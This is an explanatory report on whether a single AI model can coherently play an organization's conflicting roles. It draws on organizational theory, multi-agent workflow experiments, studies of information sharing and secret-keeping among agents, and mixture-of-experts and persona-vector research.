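# Can one AI agent coherently hold the conflicting professional perspectives of a whole organization?

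## What would it mean for one agent to hold an organization's perspectives?

Organizations divide their concerns among people. In a software company, an engineer is responsible for the product's reliability, a manager for meeting the deadline, and a critic for finding faults in the work of both. They often disagree, and much of running the company consists of turning their disagreements into decisions. Since 2023, developers have built systems in which a single artificial intelligence (AI) model fills all of these roles. We can count the agents in a human team by counting the people, but it is unclear how many agents there are when one model fills three roles. There might be one agent with several viewpoints, or several agents that share the same model. If there is only one, it is not obvious that it can hold conflicting viewpoints and still act coherently.

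The models in this report are large language models, networks trained on a great deal of text to produce the next words of a passage. *Model* here means the trained network with its one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many users can share a model at once. Each running conversation is a separate *instance* with its own *context*, the text the model can draw on to produce its next words, including instructions, earlier turns and tool results. Two instances of one model may have only their weights in common. Text in one instance's context has no effect on the other instance unless a person or a program copies it across.

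A model becomes an *agent* when a developer runs it in a loop with instructions, tools and a goal, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. To make the agent act as an engineer, the developer adds a *role prompt*, an instruction to take on a given profession. The computer scientist Andrew Ng gives an example in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024): "You are an expert in writing clear, efficient code." The character the model then presents, with its traits, knowledge and aims, is its *persona*. If the developer replaces Ng's sentence with one about finding faults in other people's code, the same model acts as a critic.

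### A release on Friday

Suppose a team of three must decide on Wednesday whether to release a new version of its booking software on Friday. Each member knows something the others do not, wants something different, and asks for a different amount of proof.

| Role | Information | Aim | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Test logs: the new version lost a booking in 2 of 50 runs under heavy load, and nobody knows why | Software that does not fail | No release until someone has found the cause and fixed it |
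| Manager | A contract that promises the new version to a large customer by Friday | A kept promise and a kept customer | The release will probably do more good than harm |
| Critic | The test plan, which leaves out accounts more than a year old | No fault that the others have missed | A claim stands only after a serious attempt to refute it has failed |

The team can release on Friday, postpone, or release to a small group of users first. Some of the disagreement would go away if the three pooled what they know, because the manager may not know about the lost bookings and the engineer may not know about the contract. The rest would remain even if they all knew the same facts, because they also disagree about how much certainty a release needs. The engineer can still think that two unexplained failures in 50 are too many, and the manager can still think that they are a tolerable risk for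 one weekend.

### How one model comes to play the whole team

Two 2023 research projects, ChatDev and MetaGPT, made the simulated software company a familiar design. ChatDev gave instances of a language model roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and had them turn an idea into finished code through conversation. MetaGPT used similar roles, but each role passed the next a structured document, such as a list of requirements.

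Ng granted that it may seem odd to speak of several agents when every call goes to the same model, but gave two reasons for doing so. First, a prompt for one role can state what matters in that role's share of the work, such as clear code as opposed to highly secure code. Second, Ng finds that roles make programming easier, just as a web browser is easier to write when its work is split into several processes, even if they all run on a single processor. Convenience is a decent reason to build software this way, but it doesn't settle how many agents there are, since a browser that runs as ten processes still runs on one computer.

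A current example is MoMoA, an experimental coding system described in Google Labs' *An Orchestrated Dynamic Mixture of Mixture of Agents*. An orchestrating instance splits the user's request into tasks. For each task, a model chooses a "room", such as engineering or documentation, and two expert personas to work in it. The two experts take turns, using tools and arguing, until they agree that the task is complete, then report to the orchestrator. When the orchestrator considers the whole project finished, it must start a validation phase, in which further experts compare the result with the original request.

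Google Labs writes the conflict into the prompts. It instructs both experts to question assumptions and recheck each other's calculations in a "direct, almost combative, yet constructive feedback style". It also gives them conflicting briefs. The Conservative Senior Developer is "the guardian of code quality, stability, and long-term maintainability" and prefers proven, low-risk solutions, while the Creative Developer looks for unconventional ones. Each expert can also have its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are.

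The contexts are also separate. The orchestrator sees a room's report and the changed files, but not the conversation behind them, and no room has access to another room's conversation. In a case like the Friday release, if the two experts settle a disagreement between themselves, or one of them just gives up, the orchestrator learns of it only if it is in the report.

A role's definition in MoMoA can also specify which model runs it, so the design allows both a *same-model team*, whose roles all run on one model, and a *mixed-model team*, whose roles run on different models. Research papers usually call these "homogeneous" and "heterogeneous" multi-agent systems. MoMoA's "experts" are prompts, unrelated to mixture of experts, which builds a single network out of many sub-networks.

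Other products present the team to the user differently. OpenExecutive, from Sente Labs, offers advice to company heads. *SenteLabsAI/OpenExecutive* (Downes, 2026) quotes a description of it as "a single coherent executive persona backed by 8 specialist Claude agents" (Claude is Anthropic's model). In Agent Teams, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the user sees the division of labor. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute gives the example of one agent that analyzes data, another that drafts the report and a third that checks the quality of the output.

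### Why organizations give perspectives to different people

These designs copy the division of labor in a human company. According to one old account, that division matters because a person's job shapes what they notice. DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon (1958) gave 23 executives of a manufacturing firm a long written case about a steel company and asked each to name the most important problem facing that steel company. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Dearborn and Simon concluded that executives pick out the parts of a situation that bear on their own department's goals, even when the question concerns the whole company.

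Twenty-three people is a small sample, and later studies complicated the result. *Selectivity and selective perception* (James Walsh, 1988) measured managers' full work histories and beliefs, and found that the managers were not the "simple-minded information processors" that the earlier finding might suggest. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995) found that executives' functional background affected which changes they noticed in their firm's effectiveness, but not which changes they noticed in its environment.

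*The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997), a replication and the most useful of the follow-ups, found that experience in an area can make people overlook things as well as notice them. It also traced the conflicting results to differences in experimental procedure. Managers perceive more broadly when the researcher encourages them to identify more problems, and Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one. So it seems likely that a job affects what comes to mind first more strongly than what a person is able to see at all. The engineer will mention the lost bookings when asked for the main obstacle to a Friday release, but may well get to the customer when asked for ten considerations.

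Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, gave reasons to think a firm would be mistaken to ask everyone to consider everything, even if people can see more broadly when asked. They studied firms in the chemical, food and packaging industries. *Differentiation* was their term for how much managers in different departments differ in their goals, time horizons and ways of working. *Integration* was their term for the quality of collaboration among departments that have to act together. The more the departments differed, the harder it was to get them to collaborate. Yet the most successful firms in the fast-changing plastics business had a great deal of both, and often gave particular people or teams the job of bringing the departments together. Not every firm needs so much of either. The podcast Talking About Organizations places the work in the contingency school, which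 holds that the best way to organize depends on a firm's circumstances.

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March doubted that a firm has goals of its own: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Robert Gibbons, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, 2019). They described a firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree on its purpose. It manages their disagreements through what they called quasi-resolution of conflict. The review *Content and process* (2023) describes how this works. Each department deals with its own limited set of problems. Managers attend to goals one after another, in some order of priority, to avoid weighing them against each other. Spare resources ("slack") reduce competition. When all this fails, someone higher up decides.

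Most of these devices would be available to the team with the Friday deadline. It could release now and spend the following two weeks on the lost bookings, which is sequential attention. A spare week in the schedule would have prevented the argument. Or the manager could win the engineer's consent by promising that no later version will be released with an unexplained failure. Cyert and March called such promises policy commitments and, as Gibbons explains, held that a coalition works out its goals largely by trading them.

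None of these devices makes the goals consistent. Cyert and March wrote that the procedures "do not reduce all goals to a common dimension". Goals also do not keep a fixed weight. *Content and process* reports a study in which Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve found that airlines responded more strongly to poor safety results when profits were also low. Their explanation is that managers in that position fear for the firm's survival, and an accident could put it out of business.

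Gibbons also contrasts Simon with March in a way that is directly relevant to AI. Simon was mainly concerned with people's limited attention and knowledge, which mean that an organization can be more rational than any of its members. March focused on the fact that members want different things. Whoever holds the test logs can slant the report, everyone else learns to discount it, and the organization ends up less rational than its members.

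On Simon's account alone, a model that could take in the logs, the contract and the test plan together would have little use for separate roles. Present systems can't quite do this. Google Labs isolates its contexts partly because a long context with contradictory instructions can lead a model to apply guidance to the wrong part of the work, so the problem Simon described remains. March's account applies less easily to AI agents. An instance in the engineer's role has no career or department to protect, so the developer has to write the conflict into the prompt. Having no such stake may remove one motive for slanting the report, but it also removes the motive that keeps a human engineer arguing after the manager has repeatedly said no.

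### Three ways to hold a perspective

People use "holding a perspective" for at least three different things, and a system can manage one without the others.

The least demanding way to hold a perspective is to *describe* it. An agent does this when it writes "the engineer is worried about two lost bookings in 50 test runs", as a journalist might after a short interview. The description is adequate if the engineer would accept it.

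To *speak from* a perspective, an agent has to deal with facts that nobody prepared it for. If the manager offers to add servers before Friday, an agent speaking from the engineer's perspective will ask whether the heavy load caused the lost bookings or only exposed an existing fault. No summary written on Wednesday contains that question, so the agent has to produce it from the engineer's knowledge and standards.

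The remaining sense is to *let the perspective change the decision*. The test is to change the evidence and see whether the decision changes. If the agent recommends a Friday release with equal confidence whether the logs show two failures, none, or 20, the engineer's perspective had no part in the decision, however well the agent voiced it. A perspective can also strongly influence a decision without anyone voicing it, as reliability does when an automatic rule blocks any release with a failing test.

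A perspective can change a decision even when the decision goes against it. The team might still release on Friday, but only to a twentieth of its users and with an engineer on call over the weekend, a plan that makes sense only as a response to the logs. This last sense of holding a perspective matters most to an organization, because it brings in a critic to get better releases. Speaking from the critic's role is mostly a means to that, but an important one, because a fixed rule can't respond to an offer of more servers.

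### Role fidelity, separation and integration

An agent that holds an organization's perspectives in this full sense has to meet three requirements.

*Role fidelity* is how far a role keeps to its own knowledge, aims and standards over time. For example, the engineer role might start by insisting that the cause of the failures be found and fixed before the release. After four messages from the manager, it might write that the failures are rare and the release is probably fine. It would still talk about load tests, but it would have adopted the manager's standard of proof. A role can change its position and keep its fidelity if its own standard has been met, so the engineer should accept the release if the manager shows that someone has found and fixed the cause.

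*Separation* is the degree to which one role's judgment forms without another role's information and errors. Suppose one instance writes all three parts in a single conversation, starting with the manager. When it writes the engineer's risk estimate, the contract and the manager's arguments are already in its context. The estimate may sound convincingly like an engineer's but still lean towards Friday, in which case the instance has achieved fidelity of manner without separation.

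Separate contexts deal with part of this. In MoMoA, an instance that gives a second opinion receives the question, the user's request and the project files, but not the conversation that led to the question. Separate contexts cannot remove an error that comes from the weights. If the model has a mistaken belief about how the database handles heavy load, the engineer and the critic may both repeat it, even if they have never communicated. Separating contexts is also different from separation of duties, the auditor's rule that nobody should approve their own work. That rule limits what people may do and has little to do with how they form judgments.

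*Integration* means turning the roles' conflicting judgments into one consistent position that guides action. This is narrower than the sense used by Lawrence and Lorsch, who meant the state of collaboration between departments. An agent fails to integrate the roles' judgments if it tells the customer to expect the new version on Friday but tells the engineer to hold the release until someone finds the cause. Each message may suit the role that sent it, but together they commit the team to something it cannot do.

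People could disagree about how much consistency to require of the agent. Under a strict standard, it would have to rank reliability, punctuality and thoroughness the same way for every release. Few firms could meet that standard if Cyert and March are right, and it seems odd to ask more of the agent than of the organization whose perspectives it is meant to hold. One could object that people do expect more consistency from individuals than from firms. A colleague who put reliability first on Monday and the deadline first on Tuesday, with no change in the facts, would seem confused. Under the weaker standard, the agent only has to take one position on the decision at hand and act on it. That is enough for the Friday release, and it does not assume that the agent is like a single person.

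Integration is easy to achieve without separation. An agent with the rule "always keep the contract date" will be perfectly consistent but will have ignored two of the three roles. Achieving both is difficult because the roles must exchange information before they can reach a common position, and after the exchange their judgments are no longer independent. A team can partly avoid this problem by having the engineer, the manager and the critic each write down a judgment before they read the others' and begin to argue. The team can then check the final plan against those judgments. If the engineer wrote "do not release" on Wednesday and the final plan is to release, the plan should show what answered the objection or state that the team went ahead despite it.

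## Is one agent playing every role different from a team of copies?

A developer who wants an engineer, a manager and a critic to judge the Friday release could start three instances of a model and pass messages among them, or keep a single conversation open and change the role prompt at each turn. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the single conversation can produce exactly what the three instances would have produced, even though it looks less like a team. This holds under certain conditions, including that every role runs on the same model.

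### The simulation argument

Xu and colleagues describe a team as a *workflow*, a graph whose nodes are agents. Each agent consists of a base model, a system prompt that sets its role, and a set of tools. The edges determine where each agent sends its output and under what conditions. For example, the release plan might go back to the engineer whenever the critic objects. Agents in a same-model team can differ only in their prompts, tools and places in the graph.

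Running the workflow produces a transcript. At each step, a routing rule picks the next agent, and any tool it should use, based on the history so far. The model writes a message from that agent's prompt and the history. The message and any tool result are then added to the history.

The single-agent version is a simulator that keeps one conversation. At each step it puts in the role prompt of whichever agent comes next, supplies the same history, and generates a message with the same model and settings. Proposition 1 of the paper is that the simulator and the team have the same probability distribution over transcripts, given three conditions:

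- Tools are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same result.
- Routing depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs.
- Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words, either follows a deterministic rule or uses the same random numbers in both versions.

The proof is a short induction. Given role prompt p and history h, model b assigns probabilities b(· | p, h) to the possible next messages. Both versions start with only the task as their history. If their histories match before a later step, the routing rule picks the same role in both, say the engineer. The team's engineer instance and the simulator then both draw their message from b(· | engineer prompt, h). Any tool returns the same result to both, so the histories still match after the step, and the argument repeats until the workflow ends.

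The third condition is stricter than the stated result requires. Ordinary random sampling would be enough, because two independent draws from one distribution have the same distribution. Shared random numbers also make the transcripts match word for word. The most important assumption, which is built into the simulator, is that every role works from the same history h. Nothing then distinguishes "the engineer's copy" of the model from "the manager's copy", because both have the same weights and the same text.

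### Scores and costs

To test the idea, Xu and colleagues took workflows designed by automatic search and ran each one both as a team and as a single conversation. Most runs used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some workflows came from AFlow, an existing search method, and others from OneFlow, their own method, which favors fewer agents with longer prompts. In OneFlow, a "creative designer" proposes a workflow and a "critical reviewer" looks for mistakes and waste. A program then scores the result on a fifth of the benchmark's questions, and the cycle runs for up to 20 rounds. The reviewer receives cost data that the designer doesn't have, so the argument for a single agent rests partly on workflows produced by two roles with different information.

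The scores below are percentages, with the cost of the whole run in brackets.

| Benchmark | AFlow, team | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, team | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 90.1 ($0.20) | 91.1 ($0.20) | 91.6 ($0.03) | 92.1 ($0.02) |
| MBPP (coding) | 78.8 ($0.39) | 78.8 ($0.28) | 81.1 ($0.07) | 81.4 ($0.06) |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 ($1.13) | 92.9 ($0.70) | 93.0 ($0.62) | 93.3 ($0.39) |
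| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 ($2.34) | 53.8 ($2.04) | 53.4 ($0.82) | 54.1 ($0.68) |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 ($1.44) | 68.4 ($0.53) | 73.5 ($0.28) | 73.5 ($0.28) |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 ($0.77) | 81.1 ($0.35) | 81.1 ($0.32) | 81.7 ($0.28) |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the single agent matches or slightly exceeds the team. This fits the results for OneFlow, whose scores change by less than a point, but overstates those for AFlow. As a single agent, AFlow does worse on four of the six benchmarks and loses 3.7 points on HotpotQA, where a question may require facts from several passages. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning with tools, the single agent matched the team's success rate at a lower cost.

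These runs do not quite test the proposition. The simulator in the proof replaces one role prompt with another, while the one in the experiment added each new role prompt to the end of the conversation and kept everything before it, including the other roles' prompts. The team's agents had less text to work from. In runs with Qwen-3 8B, a model with downloadable weights, the AFlow team's separate calls used an average total of 2,302 input tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with 3,269 for the single conversation. Because the two versions gave the model different text, the theorem does not predict how their scores should compare. The experiment instead measures whether the extra context helps. It seems to have helped Qwen, whose AFlow score on HumanEval rose from 86.8 to 90.5 percent, and may have hurt GPT-4o mini on HotpotQA.

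Adding role prompts at the end of the conversation saves computation. As a model processes a token, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. A server can cache these instead of recomputing them, but they stay valid only while the text before them is unchanged. A new role prompt at the top would therefore make the whole cache useless, while one at the end leaves it intact. With separate calls and no shared cache, a team has to process the full context at each step, whereas a single conversation processes only the text added since the last step. Both also need computation to generate their responses.

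Suppose the logs, the contract and the test plan total 10,000 tokens, and each of the three roles writes a 500-token opinion. Leaving the role prompts aside, three separate calls process 10,000, 10,500 and 11,000 tokens of input, or 31,500 in all. The single conversation processes the documents once and then the first two opinions, for a total of 11,000 tokens.

The real savings are less certain than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini through a commercial API, so they had to estimate the single agent's cost by simulating an ideal cache. With Qwen they measured the time directly and found little difference. Using a single agent cut AFlow's time per problem from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds and made OneFlow slightly slower. Separate instances can also share cached text if their prompts begin with the same documents and the server allows it. The saving therefore comes from the overlap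 in what the roles read, and we can't infer the number of agents from it.

Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, went further and combined a whole team into one model call, with a labeled section of the answer for each role. Token use fell by 54 percent on average and waiting time by about half. Accuracy fell by two points on one benchmark, rose by four on another, and stayed at 100 percent on a third, where accuracy meant only that the code was syntactically valid.

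Li also found that models struggle to pick the right skill from a long list, which could limit one agent's ability to play every role in a large firm. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time when the list had up to 20 skills, but only about 20 percent of the time when it had 200. Similar skills caused many of the errors, and neither model made a mistake with 20 clearly different ones. An organization's roles overlap a good deal (a tester, a reviewer and an auditor, for example), so a single agent may have trouble choosing the right one well before the list reaches 200. Sorting the skills into groups and choosing the group first helped.

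### Where the equivalence stops

In a team with separate contexts, the engineer's risk estimate comes from b(· | engineer prompt, logs). In a shared conversation, it may come from b(· | engineer prompt, logs, contract, manager's arguments). These distributions need not be equal, so the induction fails at the first step where one role lacks information that another has. Li states explicitly that a team can become a single agent only if its members share their history and have no private state.

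Li also lists debate among the designs that one agent cannot reproduce, reasoning that debaters have opposed objectives. This seems wrong, or at least too broad. An instance's objective is text in its prompt. If two debaters have opposite instructions but everything they write goes into a shared transcript, all the conditions of Proposition 1 can hold, and one model playing both sides in turn will reproduce the debate. Li's exclusion makes sense for debaters who plan in private.

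The equivalence also fails when the team uses more than one base model. Two models give different probabilities to the same continuation of the same text, so a single model simulating the team no longer draws from the right distribution. Xu and colleagues emphasize that two models can't share a cache, but that affects only the cost. A mixed-model team is not necessarily better, though. In a pilot, a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5 on DROP, above the 83.1 of AFlow's GPT-4o mini team but below the 87.5 that OneFlow reached with Haiku alone.

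Privacy is easier to restore than a missing model. A program can keep a separate file for each role. It loads the engineer's file, has the model generate the engineer's message, saves it, clears the context and loads the manager's file. The induction then works again, using each role's own history instead of the shared one. One model run by one program can therefore reproduce even a team whose members have private information. Little remains of the single conversation, however, because the roles no longer reuse one another's cached text and the engineer's context may contain no sign that there is a manager.

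Someone could describe this system as one agent with three sets of notes, or as three agents taking turns on one machine. Both descriptions predict the same outputs, so choosing between them is partly a matter of convenience. But the model either had the contract in its context when it produced the engineer's estimate or it didn't, and that fact affects how much weight the estimate deserves as an independent judgment.

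### One author for both sides of a conversation

It might seem enough to leave the contract in the context and tell the model to write the engineer's part as if it weren't there. An older experiment gives reason to doubt this. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, used a set of 90 social situations in which two characters have private goals, such as selling a chair for $100 and buying it for $80. They compared three arrangements:

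- In "script" mode, one model had both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation at once.
- In "agents" mode, two instances took turns, each with only its own character's information.
- In "mindreaders" mode, two instances took turns, and each also had the other character's information.

They ran 450 conversations for each model in each mode, and GPT-4 scored how far the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 scored 6.95 as separate agents, 7.45 as mindreaders and 8.44 as a scriptwriter. Mixtral, an open model, scored 7.49, 8.30 and 8.40. Open information accounts for almost all of Mixtral's gain from separate agents to scriptwriter, but only about a third of GPT-3.5's. The rest of GPT-3.5's gain presumably comes from writing both parts at once, from outside the roles. This is consistent with Proposition 1, because its simulator takes one turn at a time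 from inside a role.

Human raters also found the scripts more natural than the separate agents' conversations, which were wordy. But the scripts succeeded partly because the model writing both characters used information that one of them shouldn't have had. When the two characters had to find a mutual friend, the scripted ones named that friend 13 percent of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39 percent for separate agents. Scripted buyers and sellers reached a deal 94 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for separate agents. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on scripts, its separate agents reached a deal 93 percent of the time, apparently because they had picked up the scripts' agreeable style. If one model scripts the argument about the Friday release, the engineer and the manager will probably agree, but that will be weak evidence that anyone has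 answered the engineer's objection.

The gap persisted in a later comparison with GPT-4o. *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) placed 50 new characters in the same kind of situations. Model judges scored the scripts higher than the separate agents on achieving goals (8.87 against 6.54) and on fluency (98.6 against 87.3 out of 100). The scripts were worse at keeping secrets. In one, a character mentions only "a personal situation" and the other replies "Family comes first", though nobody has mentioned family.

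The study's 22 human raters saw a much smaller difference in goal scores (3.82 against 3.76 out of 5), so the model judges may exaggerate it. Shangguan and colleagues also built separate agents that first infer what the other character believes and wants, then choose among several possible replies. These agents scored 7.92 for goals and leaked fewer secrets than either of the other two setups. Separate agents therefore seem able to recover more than half of the scripts' advantage without seeing each other's private information. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, though, so the gap may be different with current models.

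### What private contexts cost

Keeping every context private may protect each role's independence, but the team still has to combine its information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with 65 tasks of a kind that social psychologists use on human groups. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts favor the wrong destination, but each agent also has one fact that the others lack, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. The right destination is clear only from all the facts together, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

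Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts. Human groups also had trouble on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts from the start.

The agents could use facts well enough once they had them, but they were poor at sharing them. When Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose everything in its opening message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. A milder procedure brought it to 80 percent, with two rounds in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, followed by a vote. Simply asking the agents to share all their information brought accuracy to only 47 percent on a set of three tasks. This suggests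 that, for the Friday release, the program should copy the logs, the contract and the test plan to everyone after the independent first judgments, rather than rely on the roles to mention what matters.

Full disclosure isn't always acceptable. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 workplace scenarios in which some facts may go to everyone, some only to certain colleagues by private message, and some to nobody. In one, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the human resources officer must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. All the agents in a scenario run on the same model. The overall score combines sharing the right facts, asking the right colleague, speed and avoiding serious leaks, and a bad failure on any one of these pulls it towards zero. GPT-5, the best of the six models, scored 0.62 out of 1. A private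 context keeps the manager's information from the engineer only if the manager's instance leaves that information out of its messages.

### Goldberg's criteria, applied to the release

In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) argues that most systems sold as teams of agents are single agents made of modules. Goldberg considers a system multi-agent when at least some of its parts have a private state, which the other parts cannot observe, that persists from one call to the next and affects what the part does later. For a language model, this state is mainly the conversation history. Using different prompts, roles, tools or models is not enough by this definition, and neither is running parts in parallel or collecting several opinions.

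If all three roles in the Friday release share one conversation, the critic has no private state, and Goldberg would call the system a single agent with several roles. If the program instead starts a new critic each time the plan changes and gives it only the current plan, the critic's context is private while it works, but none of it is kept after the call. Goldberg compares this arrangement to a function in a program, which takes an input, returns a result and keeps no record of having run.

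Finally, suppose the critic keeps its own notes. On Wednesday it asks for a test on accounts more than a year old. On Thursday the manager presents a revised plan that doesn't mention old accounts. A critic with notes can point out that its request has disappeared, while a new one would have to discover the omission on its own. This system passes Goldberg's test. The notes could also do harm, for instance if the critic keeps pursuing an objection that no longer applies. Passing the test also doesn't show whether a fresh reviewer would find more faults.

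On these criteria, separate agents can be exact copies of one another, and a team that mixes models can still be a single agent. This is consistent with Proposition 1, where using a different model breaks the equivalence, because Xu and colleagues ask whether one model can reproduce a team's output, while Goldberg asks whether the parts of a system have their own histories.

Goldberg grants that a program could give a "single agent" private, persistent states, but would call the result multi-agent. This settles the case of the three separate files by definition, but the definition is useful because it makes the number of agents depend on what information each role could have used.

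Being multi-agent in this sense isn't always an advantage. Goldberg points out that one agent with all the information may do better, just as a person who delegates part of a project may lose sight of how the parts fit together. Graham Neubig, in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, makes a similar case from experience with the coding system OpenHands. When one agent passes another only a summary of its work, the summary often omits details the next agent needs. An agent whose only job is to verify a fix may also lack the tools to search for the fault. Neubig makes exceptions for agents that have privileged information and agents that act for different people. The Friday release could fall under both exceptions if the contract has confidential terms and the engineer and the manager are real employees, each with their own assistant.

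Goldberg also describes a kind of system that would be much harder to reproduce in one conversation, in which agents work asynchronously. Each agent sends messages without waiting for a reply, and messages can arrive while it is busy. Suppose a test run loses a third booking on Thursday night while the manager's instance is writing to the customer. The manager's instance can change the message if the engineer's warning arrives in time, but a minute later the customer already has a promise. The outcome then depends on timing as well as the visible history, so Proposition 1 no longer applies.

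## What inside a model corresponds to a professional role?

The same weights produce the engineer's estimate and the critic's objection, so any difference between the two roles has to arise while the model processes text. Many current models contain parts called experts, but the name does not imply that one part corresponds to the engineer and another to the critic.

### The experts in a mixture of experts

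A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads and updates the token's *activation*, a list of numbers (usually thousands). One part of the layer, the feed-forward network, transforms each token's activation separately. To save computation, a *mixture of experts* replaces this network with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites designs that use only 2 to 15 percent of a model's parameters on any one input.

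For a token with activation x, the router gives every expert i a gate value g_i(x). The gate values are positive and add up to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest gate values, and its output is

y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i.

Suppose a layer has eight experts, k is 2, and the token is "lost" in "lost a booking in 2 of 50 runs". The router gives expert 3 a gate value of 0.5 and expert 7 a gate value of 0.3, and the other six share the remaining 0.2. Only experts 3 and 7 run. If activations had just two numbers, and expert 3 produced (2, 0) and expert 7 produced (0, 1), the layer's output would be 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.3). The model adds this to the token's activation and moves on. (Some models first rescale the chosen gate values so that they add up to 1.)

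The next token may go to experts 1 and 3, and the next layer has its own router and experts. With 24 such layers, the routers make 4,800 expert selections for a 100-token opinion from the engineer, so no single expert produces the opinion.

Training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest with little to learn from. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use, a practice called load balancing. One common penalty is N Σ f_i p_i, where N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of selections that go to expert i, and p_i is that expert's average gate value. With eight experts, the penalty is 1 if all of them are used equally and 4 if only two are used, each equally.

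Load balancing makes experts less likely to specialize in a subject. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small training batch may contain few subjects. If most of a batch is medical text, spreading it evenly sends medical tokens to every expert. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove, for a simplified model, that load balancing pushes the router to ignore the component that the tokens' activations share. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, but not in models that balance their experts without a load-balancing penalty. A role prompt presumably affects all the tokens of an answer in a similar way. If so, its effect is a shared component of this kind, which a router may learn to ignore, at least when training batches are small.

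### What experts specialize in

Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023, gave an early reason for doubt because its experts showed little specialization. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because Mistral built the experts from an existing ordinary network. Later models show more specialization, but mostly in things much narrower than a profession.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model describe several hundred experts, using the passages on which each had its largest effect. One expert handles chemical suffixes such as "-amine", one continues phrases after "and", and one closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A few are closer to covering a subject, such as one for patents and legal citations. To check the descriptions, Herbst and colleagues wrote new test sentences for 30 experts. In most cases the matching expert was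 among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. When a sentence was meant for a different expert, the router didn't select the expert being tested at all in 80 percent of cases.

Lasy and colleagues found less unity within each expert than Herbst and colleagues did. For each expert, they took the 20 text features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, and random sorting would spread them over about 17. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller open model. Lasy and colleagues explain that unrelated subjects can share an expert with little loss because they rarely appear together. The disagreement may come partly from method, since an expert can have one function where its effect is largest and many lesser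 ones elsewhere.

Specialization by subject is easier to find in the neurons inside experts than in whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the individual neurons of six models by their contribution to text on mathematics, medicine, code and other categories. Two samples from the same category shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons (the highest-ranked 6.25 percent), compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different categories and about 6 percent expected by chance. Each category's neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also served other categories. The overlap also depended on the form of the task. Multiple-choice questions and free writing in the same category shared only about 35 percent of their top neurons.

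Even perfect specialization by subject would not separate the engineer from the manager, because on Wednesday both are discussing the same booking software and possibly the same test logs. They differ in what they want and in how much proof they ask for, and a neuron that responds to software text can serve both equally well. An expert also just transforms one token's activation, which the layer adds to the other chosen experts' outputs, so it does not represent a professional position.

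Training can tie something closer to a viewpoint to particular experts. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) trained three models to follow users' stated preferences, such as a formal style or an explanation for beginners. They found between 111 and 157 internal features specific to each trained model and traced them to small, stable sets of experts. Boosting those experts moved the original model's behavior towards that of the trained one. But Islam and colleagues had trained the routers first and then only the most-used experts, which made this result more likely. The preferences were also about how to answer, which is different from holding a professional position, such as wanting a release postponed.

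### Persona vectors

A better candidate for what corresponds to a role is a direction in the space of a model's activations. If playing a critic shifts the activations in a consistent way, researchers can measure that shift as a list of numbers, called a *persona vector*, and add it to the model's activations.

Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, describe how to extract one. They write prompts that call for the persona and contrasting prompts that don't, and collect answers under both. A judge model removes answers that don't match their prompts. They then average the activations at one layer over each group of answers and subtract:

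v = (mean activation with the persona) − (mean activation without it).

The subtraction removes most of what the two groups share, such as the topic of the questions. With two-number activations, if the average is (3, 1) for the critic's answers and (1, 2) for the uncritical answers, the persona vector is (2, −1).

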